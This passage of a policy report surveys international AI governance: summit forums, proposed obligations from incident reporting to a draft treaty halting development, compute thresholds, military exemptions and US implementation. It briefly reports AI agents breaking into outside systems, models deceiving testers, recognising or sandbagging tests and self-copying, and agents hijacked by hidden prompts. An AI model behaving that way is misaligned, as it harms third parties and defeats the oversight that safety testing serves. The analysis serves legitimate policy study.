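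The Responsible AI in the Military Domain meetings began in The Hague in 2023 and cover more than autonomous weapons. They do not require consensus, so states can sign a text even if others refuse. The United States and China both endorsed the first text. At the third meeting, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed, and the United States and China declined. Nine months later, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi reached their unwritten understanding on military AI outside all these forums.

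### Could the forums combine?

The memberships of these forums overlap a lot. Brazil is a founder of the Chinese-led organisation and wants binding rules on autonomous weapons. Kazakhstan also joined it and signed the September call for control of frontier AI. Canada and Japan belong to the G7 and have signed the Council of Europe's convention. But an accord on frontier AI depends mainly on two countries, and they often sign different texts.

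| Text | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris summit, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| New Delhi summit, 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| Military AI, The Hague, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Military AI, Seoul, 2024 | Signed | Did not sign |
| Military AI, A Coruña, 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign |

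Both governments signed three of the seven texts, and none of those three is legally binding. Both are also parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where either can block a decision. Outside these meetings, the agreements with the most participants are also not legally binding. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics applies to all its member states, 194 by Hoxtell's count, but the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

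The overlap is therefore too small for a merger. A combined forum with strict duties would probably lose the United States, China or both, and one that gave both a veto would have the same trouble as the weapons talks. Who would run the forum is also a problem, because the United States is unlikely to accept a headquarters in Shanghai and China is unlikely to accept rules that the G7 wrote without it.

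Governments could still share the forums' useful work without a common membership. Any of the forums could cite the UN panel's findings, and the OECD could invite Chinese companies to answer its questionnaire without asking China to join. The international network of AI safety institutes could design tests based on the panel's general warnings. Someone would have to pay for the work and keep the definitions consistent.

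### Do states choose the weakest duties?

When several forums deal with the same subject, a government can choose the one whose rules suit it best, a practice scholars call forum shopping. If states did this mostly to avoid obligations, an accord with real duties would have poor prospects as long as less demanding alternatives existed.

Some evidence suggests that weaker commitments attract more countries. The New Delhi declaration has about four times as many backers as the Council of Europe's convention has signatories, and only one signatory has ratified the convention. Negotiators also weakened the convention to attract more signatures. The difference in numbers is not conclusive, though, because every country could attend the New Delhi summit, while only Council of Europe members, the EU and countries that took part in the negotiations could sign the convention.

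The American record is harder to explain by a wish to avoid duties alone. The United States signed the convention, which is a treaty, but refused the Paris statement and the A Coruña text, neither of which would have bound it. Britain, which wanted more on national security, also refused the Paris statement.

Domestic law and a change of government explain more of the record. Each government was willing to make roughly the international commitments that it was already willing to carry out domestically. The Biden administration accepted treaty duties on public uses of AI, which it was already regulating by executive order, and resisted duties on companies, which it lacked the power to impose. The Trump administration later rescinded that order and has been more hostile to international rules of any kind. The EU ratified the treaty after adopting the AI Act.

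This is more encouraging than pure forum shopping, because domestic law can change. It also means that a treaty alone will probably not produce strict rules in a country whose government does not want them. If the United States required its own companies to test AI systems before release, it would have a reason to ask China to do the same. Until then, an American signature on such a rule would probably wait for ratification like the others.

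### The case for keeping many forums

Kerry and colleagues defended overlapping forums as natural experiments, and at least one such experiment has worked. The Council of Europe's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, which saved negotiators from writing one from scratch and gave companies the consistency they had asked for. Competition between forums can also help when one of them stalls. Russia could delay the weapons talks in Geneva, but 35 countries were still able to sign a text in A Coruña.

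The argument is weaker when nobody compares the results. Governments can count signatures easily, but signatures do not show whether companies tested their models more carefully afterwards. The OECD's questionnaire could help answer that if someone verified the replies. Attending every forum is also expensive. A large foreign ministry can send experts to Geneva, Shanghai and Paris in the same year, while a small one may have to choose, and the countries with the fewest AI specialists are likely to miss important meetings.

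## What the common rules could require

The obligations in an accord could range from sending a warning after an accident to stopping the development of stronger models. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed seven main ones, listed here roughly from least to most demanding.

| Obligation | What a state must do | What it gives up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Notify incidents | Make companies report serious failures, and warn other countries | Some secrecy about what its models can do |
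| Share test methods | Show others how its experts look for dangerous abilities | Some know-how |
| Test before release | Keep untested models off the market | Time, and the freedom to favour its own companies |
| Secure model weights | Make developers guard a model's parameters against theft | Open publication of the strongest models |
| Ban named uses or behaviours | Forbid them, and punish or correct breaches | The forbidden options, perhaps for its own agencies too |
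| Limit training | Cap or approve large training runs | Speed, and perhaps its place in the race |
| Halt development | Stop everyone on its territory from building stronger models | The benefits those models would have brought |

The order is approximate. Most governments would give up nothing by promising not to build biological weapons with AI, because since 1975 the Biological Weapons Convention has forbidden its members to make such weapons by any means. The burden of a rule also differs between states. A duty to guard model weights (another name for parameters) would be harder on China, whose companies publish many of their best models.

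### Sharing warnings and test methods

Almost everyone who wants an accord wants it to require incident reports. At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for more openness about near misses as well as serious incidents, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A near miss can be as instructive as a disaster, but it is much easier to hide because only the company knows about it.

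The Trump administration has come closest to accepting the second obligation. Trump's adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council in September that it should focus on "sharing best practices" rather than a global regulatory scheme, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Even this sharing carries risks. A test of whether a model can help make a pathogen has to cover the steps that experts find hardest, so a leaked copy could guide an attacker. A developer that knew the exact questions could also train its model to pass. States could reduce both risks by sharing how they design and run a test while keeping the questions secret.

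### Testing and guarding models

Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a stricter duty in a June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. American law would require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research (Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026)). Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a set amount of compute, and the government could block an unsafe release, according to a summary, *Dario Amodei Proposes Sweeping AI Policy Framework Across Five Fronts* (2026). In September he asked the UN Security Council for "common global standards for testing" models for misuse and loss of control (Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*).

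How much a state would give up depends on what follows a failed test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that the major laboratories already test their models before release, and that neither the tests nor audits of them need to have any "teeth". He has a point, because an accord that required tests but let each government ignore a bad result would mostly produce reports. The power to block a release is the part of this duty that would require states to give up the most, and the part most worth negotiating over.

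Tests before release also achieve little if someone steals the model first. The G7 already asks developers, in its code of conduct, to protect their model weights. Amodei wants stronger protection against theft and unauthorised distillation, and limits on chip sales to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. A common duty to protect weights would have unequal effects, because the leader has more worth stealing and a follower would lose one way of catching up.

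A duty to guard model weights would also conflict with open publication, since developers can't guard weights that anyone can download. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, gave the Security Council a reason to keep capable models less restricted. His company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. An accord could limit the duty to models that testers had found dangerous and let developers publish the rest.

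### Banning uses and behaviours

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including ten Nobel laureates, and 70 organisations launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They asked governments to prohibit AI uses and behaviours too dangerous to allow anywhere, and cited the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents (Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025)).

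A ban on a use restricts what people do with AI. It could, for example, forbid a defence ministry to let AI launch nuclear weapons. A ban on a behaviour restricts what a model does by itself, such as copying itself to other computers without permission. Courts can punish a person who breaks a ban on a use, but enforcing a ban on a behaviour depends on the testing duty, because a government has to test models and order changes to those that fail.

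The signatories of the Global Call for AI Red Lines wanted an agreement in operation, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. Governments will almost certainly miss that deadline. In September 2026, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still calling for common limits and independent verification (Arete News, *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’*, 2026). On 23 November, Guterres urged states to develop a framework within a year. The closest results so far are the Paris Call, which carries no penalties, and the unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on military AI.

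Fifteen months was very little time, and the precedents the campaign cites are weaker than what it demanded. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system, and the UN's negotiations on human cloning ended in 2005 with a non-binding declaration. These precedents show that states can agree something is wrong, but are poor evidence that they will quickly agree on enforcement.

Amodei proposed to the Security Council "narrow" agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons (dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026)). Such a ban would add little to what the Biological Weapons Convention already requires of governments. It would matter more if it required states to make developers prevent their models from helping anyone build such a weapon, but the agreement would then be less narrow.

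Vague wording is another risk. In July 2026 an assembly of Nobel laureates and other experts in Rome called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command (Clarke, 2026, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*). Under a treaty with that wording, every nuclear power would say that its own integration was careful and therefore allowed.

### Slowing development

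Two weeks after the Rome assembly, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they might be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody understood or controlled the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. Clarke calls the request vague, and it sets no specific limit on the pace of development. According to Fortune, the signatories wanted ways to verify a slowdown and to hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

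The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more clearly, as moderating when developers may build AI above a specified level of capability. A state with such a rule would tell its companies to wait and would want to know that its rivals were waiting too.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should slow down now, although a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers now have plenty to study in today's models. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also fears that within 6–12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

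His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- **Companies** give outside evaluators permanent access similar to an employee's, so that someone independent can confirm what they do. Anthropic has promised to do this by itself.
- **Democracies** help their companies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support.
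- **The United States and its allies** try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as verification allows.

In November Amodei added a call for "speed limits" on AI that improves itself, but repeated that a pause in training would be neither feasible nor desirable (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The third step is the weakest because he would ask Beijing to coordinate on safety while Washington kept restricting China's access to chips. A Chinese leader might see the plan as a way to keep China in second place. Beijing would probably want something in return, most obviously looser chip controls.

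### A draft treaty to halt development

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that studies the danger of superintelligence, have drafted a much stricter agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence until someone knows how to build it safely, which could take decades. Its main rules depend on how much compute a training run uses.

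| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | Free |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |

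People could keep using today's models, but companies could hardly replace them. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the limit of 10²⁴. Exceptions could allow larger runs for things like medical technology and self-driving cars. The cap on clusters would affect few individuals, because 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size, running continuously at full theoretical speed, would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only about a week to reach 10²². The cap would therefore make secretly breaking the ban impractically slow, but smaller runs that should have been reported could still escape notice.

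The United States and China would be the first members of an executive council. Both would have to agree to any council decision. A technical body would run the system day to day, and either country could veto its decisions. The head of that body could change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other states would join as ordinary parties, and the council could add members.

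The draft defines superintelligence as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that capability, so Scher and colleagues would presume that any unauthorised training above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the accused state said it only wanted a better translation system.

A halt has to cover far more countries than a duty to report incidents does. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up six months into an American pause, and that developers elsewhere might overtake both countries a couple of years into a joint pause. They would therefore deny chips to countries that stayed out, and would allow sanctions and eventually the disruption of a dangerous project.

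Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the world would lose useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and companies and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that inspections might leak secrets and that authoritarian governments might abuse the new powers. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable, and they cite surveys and statements to show that many experts put the risk at around that level.

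Someone who put the risk at 0.1% could reasonably reject the bargain. The United States would also have to give China an equal veto and let it see American training code, although China has a fifth as much compute by the UN panel's figures. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign, and suggest starting with transparency measures. The text is still useful to negotiators because it shows how much machinery the most demanding obligation needs.

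### What triggers a duty

A company or government needs to know when a duty applies. An event, such as a break-in by a company's AI agent, can trigger an incident report, and a decision to release a model can trigger a required test. Rules on training have to apply earlier, before a dangerous model exists. Almost all proposals for such rules use either training compute or the model's abilities to determine when they apply.

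A compute limit is a number that developers can check in advance, so it leaves less to argue about than a word like "dangerous". Scher and colleagues compare their limit to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground nuclear tests below 150 kilotons. But countries can still argue over whether a numerical limit has been broken. The two countries could not measure each other's explosions precisely from a distance, and the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations in the 1980s. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after they had agreed on better measurements.

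The larger problem is that a fixed compute limit becomes weaker every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model equal to one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. The last column below shows the results if efficiency improves sixfold a year instead.

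| Years from now | Compute needed, 3 times a year | Compute needed, 6 times a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²³ | 7.7 × 10²¹ |

A ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore keep developers from matching this model for just over two years at the slower rate and about fifteen months at the faster one. After four years at the faster rate, a developer could train an equally capable model without having to report the run under the draft treaty.

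Lowering the compute limit each year to offset better training methods would also mean lowering the cap on unmonitored chips, from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would soon have to monitor ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider neither practical nor desirable. Their treaty therefore also restricts research into better training methods, since a compute limit alone can work only temporarily.

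Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of average progress. After such a jump, the draft treaty would let either great power block a permanent reduction in the limit, and it would have a motive to do so if its own researchers had made the discovery. Negotiators could instead have the limit fall by two-thirds every year unless both governments agreed to keep it, so that neither could stop the yearly reduction alone.

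### What capability tests can miss

A capability threshold does not decay in this way, because a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous however little compute went into it. Scher and colleagues would prefer a capability threshold, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. By the time a test finds the danger, the model already exists and someone could steal it. The model might also act dangerously during the test, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

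Outside testers will learn more about a model's capabilities if they can remove its safeguards, train it further and give it tools than if they can only send questions to the finished product. A successful test proves that a model has an ability, but a model may fail only because the testers prompted it badly or because it held back. A model that behaves well only when tested could pass every test in an accord, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told governments in July that frontier models can deceive people and recognise when someone is testing them (dpa-AFX's *At UN Summit UN Chief Calls For Far-reaching, Worldwide Controls On AI*).

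The two kinds of threshold fail in different ways, so it makes sense to combine them. The rules could require developers to test models above a compute threshold, as in Amodei's June proposal, and the test results could determine what happens next. An error in the compute threshold would then leave some models untested or subject some harmless ones to a test, which is less serious than banning the wrong models. The threshold still has to fall over time, and authorities should be able to test a smaller model that shows alarming abilities.

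*Coordinated pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, describes what could follow a failed test. A developer whose model failed would pause some of its work. Other developers would learn of the result and pause related work too, until they had suitable precautions in place. This would limit development only when there is evidence of danger, so it would be less disruptive than a general halt. But it would also give every developer a reason to test less thoroughly, since a worrying result would stop its own work.

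### Military and intelligence use

Most governments that sign AI agreements exempt the parts of the state that might use AI most aggressively. The Council of Europe's convention excludes defence and lets a government exempt activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Even the A Coruña text on military AI asks signatories to share information about their oversight only where this is consistent with national security, according to InfoCom.

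Under the EU's version, a model that serves both an army and a hospital is not exclusively military, so the law still covers its civilian use. The Council of Europe's version is broader, because a government can argue that many activities relate to its security. The A Coruña wording lets each state decide how much to reveal.

States have understandable reasons for insisting on exemptions. An honest report on a military model would reveal to an enemy what the model can do and where it fails. Governments also fear that a rival would cheat in a programme that outsiders could not see. In A Coruña, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while Russia and China move fast. Some delegates were uncomfortable even with a non-binding text because it contained more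 concrete policies than earlier ones.

The exemption is much harder to contain for AI than for most weapons, because a model like Mythos 5 can serve both a hospital's cybersecurity team and an intelligence agency's hackers. The same chips can also serve both civilian and military purposes, and Guterres has complained that chips designed for civilian use are moving to the battlefield. A rule on use can at least take account of who is using the model and why, but during training a general-purpose model may have no particular use yet. If a limit exempted military training, a government could sign a defence contract with its leading company and the training could continue as before.

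Scher and colleagues close this gap by applying their limits to states as well as companies. Their treaty would forbid a defence ministry from training a model above 10²⁴ FLOP. This fits their aim, because a superintelligence that escaped from an army would be no safer than one that escaped from a company. But restricting states also makes the two governments whose participation matters most much less likely to join.

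An AI accord could borrow a compromise from nuclear inspections. A country without nuclear weapons may remove material from international inspection to fuel a submarine, but it has to tell the International Atomic Energy Agency and promise not to use the material in a bomb. The accord could similarly let a state keep the details of a military model secret while requiring it to declare any large training run and state that the model had passed the agreed safety tests. Rivals might not believe the statement about the tests, but an undeclared run would be a clear breach if they discovered it.

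### What a civilian rule would still achieve

A rule limited to civilian AI would cover most frontier AI today, because companies build the leading models and own most of the compute. A civilian duty to report would cover the OpenAI incidents in Australia and at Hugging Face. Testing models before public release would also protect people from criminals who use commercial models, regardless of what armies do in secret. A ministry that later bought a tested model would get a safer product than it might have ordered for itself.

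These benefits get smaller further up the list of obligations. Incident reports, shared methods and tests before release are useful even if they cover only companies, since each report or test can prevent some harm by itself. A civilian limit on training would achieve less, because its purpose is to slow a race between states. If the United States and China capped their companies but exempted their armed forces, each would have to wonder whether the other had moved its best engineers and chips into a military programme. The limit could even make the race more dangerous by moving it to places where outsiders see less.

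A civilian accord should therefore start with the first three obligations and a few narrow bans. Governments that want to limit or halt training will have to include their own laboratories, or at least declare what they are exempting.

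## How each country would put the rules into effect

The mildest of these obligations would require a developer to report within 72 hours of discovering that its AI agent has broken into an outsider's computer. If states put this obligation into a treaty, the treaty would bind governments, and each would have to take seven steps before any company had to report anything.

| Step | What the state does | How it can fail |
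| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | Signs and ratifies the treaty | The legislature refuses, as the US Senate did with the nuclear test ban in 1999 |
| Domestic law | Writes the promise into a law that courts will enforce | The law never passes, or passes with exemptions |
| Authority | Names the office that receives reports | The office lacks staff or independence |
| Duty | Defines who must report what | The definition leaves out the worrying cases |
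| Inspection | Checks whether companies report everything | Officials see only what the company shows them |
| Penalty | Punishes silence | The fine costs less than the bad publicity |
| Report abroad | Passes the facts to the other parties | The government keeps them secret |

Ratifying a treaty doesn't always change the law at home. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans because the authorities had not told them of their right to consular help. The US Supreme Court agreed in 2008 that this was an international obligation, but held that it did not bind Texas courts because Congress had passed no law to carry it out. Texas executed one of the men, José Medellín, that August. An AI company could likewise argue that it was not bound by a reporting duty that existed only in a treaty.

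### Chemical weapons: a law in every country

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its parties to put its rules into domestic law. Under Article VII, each party must forbid people and companies to do what the convention forbids states to do, and set criminal penalties that also apply to its citizens abroad. Each party must also name a national authority as its contact point and tell the convention's secretariat what laws it has passed. VERTIC's *National Implementation Measures* explains that Article VI also requires parties to supervise activities involving toxic chemicals.

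By the end of July 2025, 192 of the 193 parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention had a national authority, but only 130 (67%) had laws covering all seven basic measures, such as definitions, penalties and controls on trade. Another 36 had laws covering some of the measures, and 27 had either passed none or reported none, according to the *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) from OPCW, which oversees the convention. A year earlier, 128 parties had complete laws and 29 had none, according to OPCW (2024). If two more countries finished each year, the remaining 63 would need over 30 years.

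These figures come from the governments themselves. Of the 27 without reported laws, only nine answered the secretariat's latest questionnaire. Some other governments reported less complete laws than they had reported in earlier years, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping.

An AI accord could tolerate some gaps of this kind, since few countries host the data centres needed for advanced AI. Exemptions that powerful countries write for themselves would do more damage. The law Congress passed in 1998 to implement the convention let the president refuse an international inspection that might threaten national security. Domestic law also does little when the government itself breaks the rules. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and international investigators later blamed its air force for several chemical attacks.

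China's experience with the convention shows that Beijing can build the institutions a networked accord needs. The national office is in the industry ministry, and regions with large chemical industries have their own offices down to county level, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The system also coordinates visits by international inspectors.

### Resolution 1540: an order from the Security Council

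In 2004, after a Pakistani scientist's network that sold nuclear technology was exposed, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540. It requires every state to have "appropriate effective" laws against terrorists and other private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to control related materials and exports. UN members must obey such decisions without needing to ratify them, so the resolution bound even countries that had never joined the weapons treaties.

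That dealt with consent but none of the later steps. The same text applies to a country with nuclear reactors and a large customs service and to a small island with neither. A committee of the Council records each state's laws and puts governments that need help in touch with donors, but it cannot punish anyone. Most governments have reported to it at least once, though their reports range from long lists of statutes to very little. In its reviews, the committee has found weaker controls on biological materials than on nuclear ones.

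The Council could impose an AI rule the same way, provided that none of its five permanent members vetoed it. This would suit a rule against private misuse. For example, states must already stop private groups from making biological weapons, and a new resolution could require states to make AI developers guard against helping such groups. But the United States and China both have a veto, so the Council could not limit their AI programmes without their agreement. Poorer states would also need money and experts to carry out complicated rules.

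### The Paris Agreement: pledges that states write themselves

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for industrialised countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada later left. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each state instead writes its own climate pledge and every five years submits a new one that should be more ambitious than the last. A state must submit a pledge and adopt policies aimed at meeting it, but is not legally required to meet the target.

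This greatly increased participation, and all but three of the 198 parties to the UN climate convention joined. The effect on ambition is harder to judge. When governments adopted the agreement, existing policies pointed to warming of just under 4°C this century. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme estimated 2.8°C under existing policies and 2.3–2.5°C if every state kept its pledge. That is a large improvement, partly due to cheaper solar panels and batteries, but the projections still exceed the agreement's goal of well below 2°C. Most governments also missed the February 2025 deadline for their latest pledges.

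The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Donald Trump's first withdrawal took effect in November 2020, Joe Biden brought the country back in the following February, and Trump's second withdrawal took effect in January 2026. Nearly all the other parties stayed, and their emissions cuts still reduce warming.

An AI accord could not survive an American exit so easily. Self-written pledges would also be weak for AI because a government could pledge only the tests that its companies already run, and the accord would change nothing. Such pledges might work better as a first round, in which each state published its existing rules and the others could see what was missing.

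### What an American president can promise

Barack Obama joined the Paris Agreement without a vote in the Senate. His lawyers' argument that he could do this depended on the agreement containing few new legal duties. On the last day of the negotiations, the Americans found a sentence stating that rich countries "shall" take the lead with economy-wide emission cuts, and had the word changed to "should".

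The US Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which means 67 if all of them vote. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold the Senate by 56 to 44 after the November 2026 elections. Even if every Democrat supported an AI treaty, it would need 11 Republican votes. A treaty for a popular cause can still fail, as one on the rights of disabled people did in 2012, when it got 61 votes despite drawing heavily on existing American law.

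Congress can also approve an international agreement by passing an ordinary law. The law needs a majority in both chambers, but in practice it needs 60 votes in the Senate, because a minority can otherwise block a vote. The Democrats would need four Republican votes and the president's signature. Richard Nixon used this route in 1972 for his interim agreement with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles.

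The third way is for the president to act alone through an executive agreement. This is the quickest way, but he can promise only what he already has the power to do, and the next president can usually abandon the agreement. A separate law forbids a president to limit the armed forces or their weapons in a militarily significant way without the approval of the Senate or Congress, so an accord that covered military AI would probably need a vote.

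So the choice of route depends on what federal officials can already make AI companies do, which at present is not much.

### Federal requests and state laws

The voluntary previews Trump ordered in June 2026 give federal officials up to a month to test a model before its release (Newsday, 2026). The White House finished the framework for these tests in August and kept it secret, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. Secrecy would also be a problem for an accord, because foreign governments cannot judge a test they are not allowed to see.

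The US government's main AI testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, in the Commerce Department. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent head and no longer regularly publishes its results. Broadband Breakfast's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who say the White House recently asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Some critics fear politicians will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hope the arrangement will bring it more money and attention. Both could happen, but an accord depends on foreign governments trusting the centre's findings.

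The White House Accord of September 2026 adds only voluntary duties. It includes no common test or government-appointed auditor, as Business Standard noted. In early December the six companies agreed to have an internal team and an external auditor by 31 December, and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. However, under the accord's text, "it may make sense to codify" the steps later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

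Regulators may have an indirect way to punish a company that breaks these promises. American regulators have long pursued companies for deceiving customers by ignoring their own privacy policies, and a company that advertised audits it never held could face a similar claim. Such a claim would not apply to a company that openly withdrew from its commitments. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, tells companies to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general.

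Federal agencies have written a usable definition of an incident, which the US–China channel still lacks. Guidance published on 16 October covers cases where an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that breach its operator's controls, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. It also covers near misses. If an attacker tricks the agent with a hidden prompt, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed, so a treaty that copied the definition would not cover agents hijacked this way. Companies may report incidents to CAISSI and the National Security Agency but don't have to (The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*).

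The federal government has some stronger powers, which Congress granted for other purposes. In 2023 Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, that made developers report on large training runs. Trump cancelled the order in 2025. The order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026 was an export control. These powers can deal with an emergency, but a president who relied on them for a permanent system of tests and reports would probably face legal challenges.

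Binding duties come from state laws instead. California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest must publish a safety plan, and all must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Neither law requires official approval before a release. Illinois has also enacted a frontier safety law. On 3 September, the sponsors of the three laws wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. They called on the laboratories to negotiate an independently verifiable pacing framework among themselves (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*).

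California's duty is binding but narrow, because a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or injury. Some cases of a model deceiving its developer count even without either. The intrusion into the Australian Medicare portal might not qualify. The United States also has a broader definition, but it is not binding on anyone.

California's fines are also small, at no more than $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, the level at which the heaviest duties begin. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed a permanent AI Safety Board and fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Under their bill, hiding one incident for 60 days could cost $15 million.

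### Who decides, Washington or the states?

A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, a principle lawyers call preemption. The technology industry wants Congress to use this power to create one national rulebook. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump instead ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" ones ineligible for some broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

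Although a president cannot repeal a state law by order, as the privacy group EPIC argues (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026), he can discourage legislators from passing one. A frontier AI bill in Utah cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

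The FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would originally have barred states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, the areas where state laws have the most effect. In November one of its sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, outlined a version that would set minimum federal rules and let stricter state laws remain in force. Lau and colleagues report that her Republican co-author has not yet agreed to it.

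Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA complains that states may define AI products differently and that conflicting rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The first complaint is fair, since one incident could already require reports to several offices with different deadlines. The complaint about small businesses applies little here because they do not train models with 10²⁶ FLOP.

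A federal minimum would be the better design for an accord because it would give foreign governments one American rule to rely on without cancelling existing duties. State offices are a poor substitute for a national authority because the Constitution forbids states to make treaties. States can still cooperate with foreign governments to some extent. California has run a joint carbon market with Quebec since 2014, and a federal court upheld it in 2020 after the Trump administration sued. But exchanging reports about dangerous AI models with Brussels might well provoke another lawsuit.

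### The EU's new powers

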